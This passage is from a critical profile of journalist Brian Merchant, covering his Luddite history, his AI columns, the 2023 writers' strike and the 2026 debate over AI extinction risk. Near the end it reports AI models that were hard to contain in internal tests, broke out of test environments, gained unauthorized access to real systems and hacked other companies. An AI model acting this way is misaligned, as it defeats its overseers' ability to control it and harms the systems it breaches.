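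Luddites had good reason to leave few records, since they could be hanged if they confessed. Merchant filled some of the gaps by turning oral histories into modern prose, according to *A Real and Un-Automated Horse* in the Cleveland Review of Books. For example, a comet passed over Mellor's town in 1811, but Merchant imagined what Mellor thought of it. Some of the Yorkshire stories come from Frank Peel, a local historian who published his account in 1880, nearly 70 years after the events. Such memories may preserve what people believed about the rising, but they are poor evidence of anyone's exact words. The wages, troop numbers and hangings are better documented.

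Merchant ties the story to the present partly through vocabulary. He calls factory owners "tech titans" and their mills startups, and describes an app-based company such as Uber or Amazon as a "psychic factory". The final section is reporting and includes interviews with gig workers and labor lawyers. Mueller considered Chris Smalls, who led the first successful union drive at an Amazon warehouse, its nearest equivalent to Mellor. Merchant also repeats a sentence on technological determinism from his 2019 Gizmodo article almost word for word, as a quotation in the California Review of Books shows.

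Before publication, the Columbia Journalism Review gave the subtitle of *Blood in the Machine* as "The First Rebellion Against Automation". Publishers Weekly lists the published subtitle as "The Origins of the Rebellion Against Big Tech". Publishers often choose subtitles, so the change may not have been Merchant's idea. The new subtitle suits his argument because it names an opponent rather than a process. It is also more accurate about Nottinghamshire, where the quarrel was over pay and shoddy goods. But it reveals where his comparison leads before readers open the book, which primes them to see Big Tech in every mill.

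### Bargaining or revolution

Merchant's reading of machine-breaking goes back to Hobsbawm, who called it "collective bargaining by riot". Workers could not legally strike, and employers could easily replace them if they did, but they could still stop production by breaking the machines. The tactic sometimes worked. Mueller writes that many mill owners gave in on pay and conditions, and Chayka writes that some abandoned their plans to automate.

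E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), also treated the Luddites as rational people defending customary rights, but he thought the movement came close to revolution, especially in the north. Hobsbawm's phrase fits Nottinghamshire best, where an owner could save his frames by paying more. It does not explain the killing of Horsfall, since killing an owner could not win concessions from him.

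Mueller thought Merchant too keen to present the Luddites as early trade unionists, and suggested that changing the future today's technology owners have planned "might require a few hammers". Robert Bellafiore criticized the book from the other direction in the Washington Free Beacon's *Learning From the Luddites*. He found the storytelling breathless and too absorbed in minor individuals, and asked why anyone should copy a movement that "lost handily". Yet he agreed with Merchant that the state, rather than the stocking frame, settled the contest by sending troops and holding trials.

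### Did the machines make workers better off?

The main economic objection to the Luddites is that they were wrong about where mechanization would lead. Reason's *Man Vs. Machine*, a review of Kirkpatrick Sale's earlier book on the Luddites, points out that Western living standards are far higher than in the past and credits most of the gain to human ingenuity. On this view, a successful rebellion would have kept later generations poor.

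The usual reply draws on the economic historian Robert Allen, who in 2009 described what he called "Engels' pause". By his figures, British output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages 123 percent. The objection is right about the century as a whole. But a cropper who was 20 in 1811 was nearly 50 before wages began to catch up, and by then his trade had disappeared.

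Allen's figures are averages for all British workers, so they do not measure how croppers or weavers fared. They also do not prove that the Luddites' demands would have helped. In Allen's account, the profits of the early decades paid for the investment that later raised wages, so a heavy tax on machine-made cloth might have delayed that rise. The tax might also have fed the weavers in the meantime, and the averages are not enough to decide how to weigh that benefit against the delay.

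At Gizmodo, Merchant had reported on a modern version of this problem. The study he described found long-term wage losses from automation but no mass layoffs, according to the summary in the University of Notre Dame's *There's an Automation Crisis Underway Right Now, It's Just Mostly Invisible*. He argued that such slow damage makes it harder to win support for new policies than a sudden collapse would.

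### The comparison with AI

In a Washington Post essay quoted in HOLO's *Brian Merchant Revisits the Luddite Legacy* (2023), Merchant compared inequality in the age of AI with that of the Industrial Revolution and urged readers to become Luddites too. The Luddites' history is a counterexample to two common beliefs, that technology alone determines who gains from it and that growth soon makes up for the losses of the people it displaces.

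A history of the Luddites cannot be used to predict how many jobs AI will eliminate, or how fast. Even the people selling the technology have changed their forecasts. Chayka quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, saying in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop". By 2026 Altman was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse, according to Newport in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?*.

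The Luddites' tactics would also be hard to use today. Chayka noted that if protesters attacked one data center, the software could run in another. Delton, in *What Now, Humanist?*, called the book "a superb history" but doubted that unions, weaker in the United States than at any time since 1935, could do for today's workers what Merchant hopes. She also questioned his premise that the problem is who controls a technology. Some AI developers fear that AI could cause human extinction, and a union or a democratic collective might be no better than a corporation at preventing that. The Luddites' quarrel with the mill owners offers little guidance on this risk, because it was about wages, work and who would profit from the machines.

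## Newspaper columns and workers' accounts of AI

Merchant started as technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times in January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The memo that Roush reprinted mentioned his ideas for covering what was unique about the city's technology and startup scene, and for working in audio and video as well as print. He found a larger subject in ChatGPT, which soon became a local story because of Hollywood.

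### Who profits from fear of AI

At the end of March 2023, Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Sam Altman had said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology his company was building. In the column *Afraid of AI?* (2023), Merchant argued that an executive would keep voicing such worries in public because the fear helped to sell his product.

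Merchant suggested that people try a product that might upend the world because they are curious, and that companies buy it because they are afraid. He thought the fear mattered more for revenue. ChatGPT's premium tier cost $20 a month, but he expected OpenAI to depend on large customers and on partnerships like its $10 billion deal with Microsoft. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s automated their factories largely for fear of missing out. Managers who believe that competitors are sure to adopt a machine may buy it whether or not it is useful.

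Merchant also argued that people who sincerely thought their product was dangerous would not attach it to a search engine that billions could use, as OpenAI had. Altman defended the early release as a way for OpenAI to find its mistakes while the stakes were fairly low. Merchant replied that this required the public to trust a company that was working to meet revenue projections of $1 billion for the following year.

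Merchant's explanation of how fear sells AI is persuasive, but he had less evidence that the fear was insincere. Someone who expects a rival to build a dangerous technology anyway may decide to build it first, so rushing doesn't prove that the fear is fake. Marketing also doesn't explain the open letter very well, since a pause would have held back the products that the fear was supposed to sell.

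Merchant told readers to "be nervous for the right reasons". He expected that copywriters, coders and artists would find their work "not necessarily replaced but devalued" by cheap AI output.

### The Hollywood writers' strike

The Writers Guild of America went on strike in May 2023. For *Your boss wants AI to replace you* (2023), Merchant went to the picket line at 20th Century Studios and asked the first writer willing to talk what he thought of AI. Matt Nicholas, 30, answered with an obscenity about ChatGPT, then explained that he expected studios to generate a script, however shoddy, and hire a writer to fix it. The studio would treat the AI draft as source material and pay for a rewrite, which earns less than an original script. Many writers thought fixing the AI draft would take more work than writing the script themselves.

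The guild had asked the studios to agree not to replace writers with AI. The studios offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology.

Merchant also talked to people without a union contract. The illustrator Molly Crabapple told him she had found her work in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, and that another generator, DALL-E, would imitate her if a user asked for a picture "drawn by Molly Crabapple". She said that every day another place that used to hire artists was using AI images instead. She and the journalist Marisa Mazria Katz had written an open letter urging newsrooms not to publish AI illustration, and more than 2,700 people had signed it. Illustrators couldn't shut down an industry as the screenwriters had, so they had to rely on lawsuits, petitions and the conscience of editors.

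In July, after the actors had joined the strike, Merchant argued in *Hollywood is on strike because CEOs fell for Silicon Valley's magical thinking* (2023) that the dispute was rooted in how studio executives had copied the startups of the 2010s, not in technology. Those startups had spent heavily, promised endless growth and kept their figures secret. Netflix's early original series cost about $4 million an episode, and its spending on new content later rose to $15 billion a year. When growth slowed, he wrote, the companies squeezed labor, as Uber had done with its drivers. The secrecy hurt writers and actors, who could not easily show what their work was worth without viewing figures. Their residuals, the payments they receive when a show is reused, were much lower for streaming than for network or cable television.

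The column's sources are one-sided. Merchant's main interview is with Adam Conover, a comedian who sat on the guild's negotiating committee. Merchant cites Netflix's quarterly profit of $1.5 billion in response to the studios' complaints of poverty. This is a good answer in Netflix's case, but it shows little about the finances of the rivals that had imitated it.

The strike ended in late September. The guild lists the contract's AI terms in *Artificial Intelligence*, and the central one deals with the practice Nicholas feared. AI is not a writer under the contract, so a studio that gives someone an AI-generated screenplay must treat that person as the first writer instead of paying a rewrite fee. A studio can't require writers to use AI, and it must disclose any AI-generated material it gives them. Writers may use AI if the company consents.

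Merchant's column that month was headlined *The writers' strike was the first workplace battle between humans and AI* (2023), followed by "The humans won". The writers did win on pay and credit, but the studios had rejected the guild's original proposal to ban using AI to write or rewrite scripts. Studios are still allowed to use AI, as Vice pointed out in *The Hollywood writers strike is over and yes studios can use AI*. The two sides also left open whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts. The guild only reserved the right to argue that its contract or the law forbids this.

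The next contract went a little further by requiring companies to notify the guild in writing, and include any payment due to writers, if they license scripts, or the productions based on them, to a developer training a commercial AI system. Members approved it in April 2026 with 90.38 percent of the vote, and it runs until May 2030, according to WGA (2026). The AI terms protect what a writer earns on a script but don't require studios to commission scripts. The guild's president, Michele Mulroney, spoke at the time of "industry contraction".

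Brookings (2024) called the strike a remarkable victory that mattered for all workers. Merchant held a similar view, and in May he had recommended the strike as a model for other industries. It is a model mainly for workers whose union is already strong enough to stop production, as he recognized when he wrote that freelancers lacked this protection.

### From the newspaper to the newsletter

The Los Angeles Times began laying off at least 115 people, more than a fifth of its newsroom, on January 23, 2024. According to Talking Biz News, the layoffs included Merchant and Jeff Bercovici, the editor who had hired him. The paper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, said in *L.A. Times to lay off at least 115 people in the newsroom* (2024) that it could not go on losing $30 million to $40 million a year. One cause was a fall in advertising during the Hollywood strikes, which Merchant had supported in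 his column. The union contract required the paper to lay off the least senior staff first, which probably counted against Merchant, who had been there for a year.

Later in 2024, at the AI Now Institute, Merchant returned to how AI companies make money. His report, *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024), opens with a 2019 event at which the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman how OpenAI planned to earn revenue. "OpenAI is so amorphous," she said. "But it is a business." Altman replied, in effect, that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and ask it how to make a return for investors.

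Merchant writes about the use of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most of the work people do, as a sales pitch. Although OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit, he describes it as a heavily corporate project from the start, with seed money from technology billionaires, Amazon and venture capitalists. In his account, the company marketed the promise of AGI while it released more ordinary commercial products. To business customers, the promise suggested a fully automated organization. This extends the argument of *Afraid of AI?* from customers to investors, who can also fear missing out.

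The report explains how a company could raise money before it had a working business. This doesn't show that the business would never work or that AGI was an empty promise, since a company can spend years promoting a technology and then deliver it.

Merchant also joined the Omidyar Network's Reporters in Residence program, which gives freelance journalists time for in-depth work, according to Talking Biz News. He wrote in *How to win followers and influence people (to subscribe to your newsletter)* that before he went full time on his newsletter, *Blood in the Machine*, in February 2025, he worried about whether he could make a living from it. Subscribers receive at least one written edition and one episode of his show each week. He keeps most of the newsletter free and asks readers to pay if they can. Its home page showed more than 45,000 subscribers in the fall of 2026, a total that doesn't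 separate paying readers from the rest.

### "AI Killed My Job"

The newsletter's series "AI Killed My Job" collects what Merchant calls "real-life stories of how AI is impacting working people's lives". He opens the installment on translators with a study published by Microsoft researchers in July 2025 that ranked occupations by how well generative AI could do their tasks. Interpreters and translators ranked first. The ranking measures what the software can do. An employer may use the software to dismiss a translator, cut her rate or give her more work, and only someone who knows the workplace can report which happened.

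Nicholas's account from the picket line revealed a practice that a count of employed screenwriters would miss, because the writer still has a job and only the fee has changed. His explanation was also specific enough for the guild's negotiators to write a rule against the practice. Crabapple could see her own pictures in the training data, but her statement that clients were replacing artists every day was a general impression, and checking it would require the clients' records.

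The accounts can't show how common these experiences are, because people whose jobs AI has not affected have no reason to contribute to a series called "AI Killed My Job". Workers may also be wrong about the cause, since they see the layoff and the new software but rarely the employer's budget. The timing of Merchant's own layoff could suggest that AI was the cause, since he was a columnist who wrote about AI taking creative work and lost his job a little over a year after ChatGPT appeared, but his employer blamed falling advertising and too few readers.

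### How many jobs AI has taken

By September 2026, Merchant doubted that AI had replaced workers on a large scale. Executives such as Altman and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had been forecasting a jobs apocalypse for three years. In *The real AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), Merchant wrote that it had arrived only "kind of", and that AI was mostly making workers miserable instead of replacing tens of millions of them. He relied on a report from Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers, which found that workers were growing more negative about AI. Glassdoor's reviewers also choose whether to post, so the finding is better evidence that attitudes were changing than of how many workers felt this way.

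Employment data from the first years of generative AI are mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from the American payroll company ADP. It found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations.

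The studies are compatible, since employers who stop hiring beginners can leave average pay and hours almost unchanged, at least for a while. The American result also qualifies Merchant's 2023 prediction that AI would devalue work more than replace it, because employment fell more than pay among the young workers in that study.

Both studies measured the effects of AI much weaker than what employers can buy now. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

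Each project in the index comes with a finished brief, whereas many jobs consist partly of finding out what the client wants, and the agent still failed on more than half of the projects. A score of 41.3 percent therefore doesn't mean that 41 percent of freelancers will lose their work. But the increase in the score weakens an assumption in Merchant's early columns, that employers would be replacing good human work with shoddy substitutes. If the substitute is as good, a union can no longer count on quality to make the employer hesitate. His point about management still applies, since somebody has to decide whether the savings go to owners, customers or staff.

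### "AI could kill us all"

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report published in Fortune as *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

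When friends and readers asked Merchant whether AI was going to kill everyone, he answered no in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026). He wrote that AI companies had built "enormous engines of mass surveillance, extraction, and automation" and that their systems had hacked other companies and generated kill lists for the government. But people had "programmed, calibrated, and directed them to" do this, he argued, so readers should worry about the people and corporations behind the systems. He again accused AI companies of "doom marketing", or using talk of extinction to impress investors, customers and the state with the power of their products.

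He also tried to explain why this warning had spread when earlier ones had not. In 2023 AI executives were easier to dismiss as eccentrics. Three years later their companies were far richer, and people knew more about their conduct and the physical effects of data centers. Reports of AI models going rogue had also become common. Merchant thought the fear of extinction, though mistaken, might therefore strengthen the movement against the companies.

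Coxon had anticipated the charge of marketing, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in a post that Merchant reprinted the next day in *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say*. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers toned down their language in the press to sound sensible, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, insiders are more alarmed than their public statements suggest. He was also leaving the industry, so he was giving up his share of any sales the fear might bring.

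Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and he put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Merchant acknowledged that other safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had also endorsed the warning, and that two more AI employees had quit.

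In November, Axios reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. These doubts are not forecasts of extinction, but marketing is an unlikely motive for them because they concern products the companies could otherwise be selling.

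The danger may be real even if companies gain from fear of it, just as floods are real even though insurers profit from fear of them. Merchant has good evidence that AI companies have sometimes gained this way. In this case they also stood to lose, because Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Merchant earns part of his income from readers who distrust AI companies, which doesn't make his reporting false either.

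His argument about the danger itself is weaker. He describes the fear as one of AI becoming "sentient or semi-sentient", but Coxon warned of systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources, which would be dangerous whether or not they felt anything. Merchant's claim that AI does harm because people direct it to is also hard to reconcile with that summer's events. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. As he insists, people are responsible for the models they build, but that doesn't mean they can control them.

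The philosopher's burden of proof is no lighter for people who warn of extinction. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, and nobody can check it against a record of past extinctions. The science writer Philip Ball shares Merchant's skepticism, and in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* he calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. But uncertainty about a 10 percent estimate doesn't justify setting it at zero. A flat "no" needs an argument that people will keep control of much more capable systems, and Merchant's history of the industry's marketing doesn't provide one.

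In his follow-up post, Merchant asked why the companies kept building their products if they believed those products might kill everyone. He put the question to Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor, whose book *End Times Fascism* examines how wealthy men gain power from visions of catastrophe. Coxon's explanation was that researchers could see the hazards but continued because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. He concluded that private companies should not be making the decision alone, and Merchant agrees.
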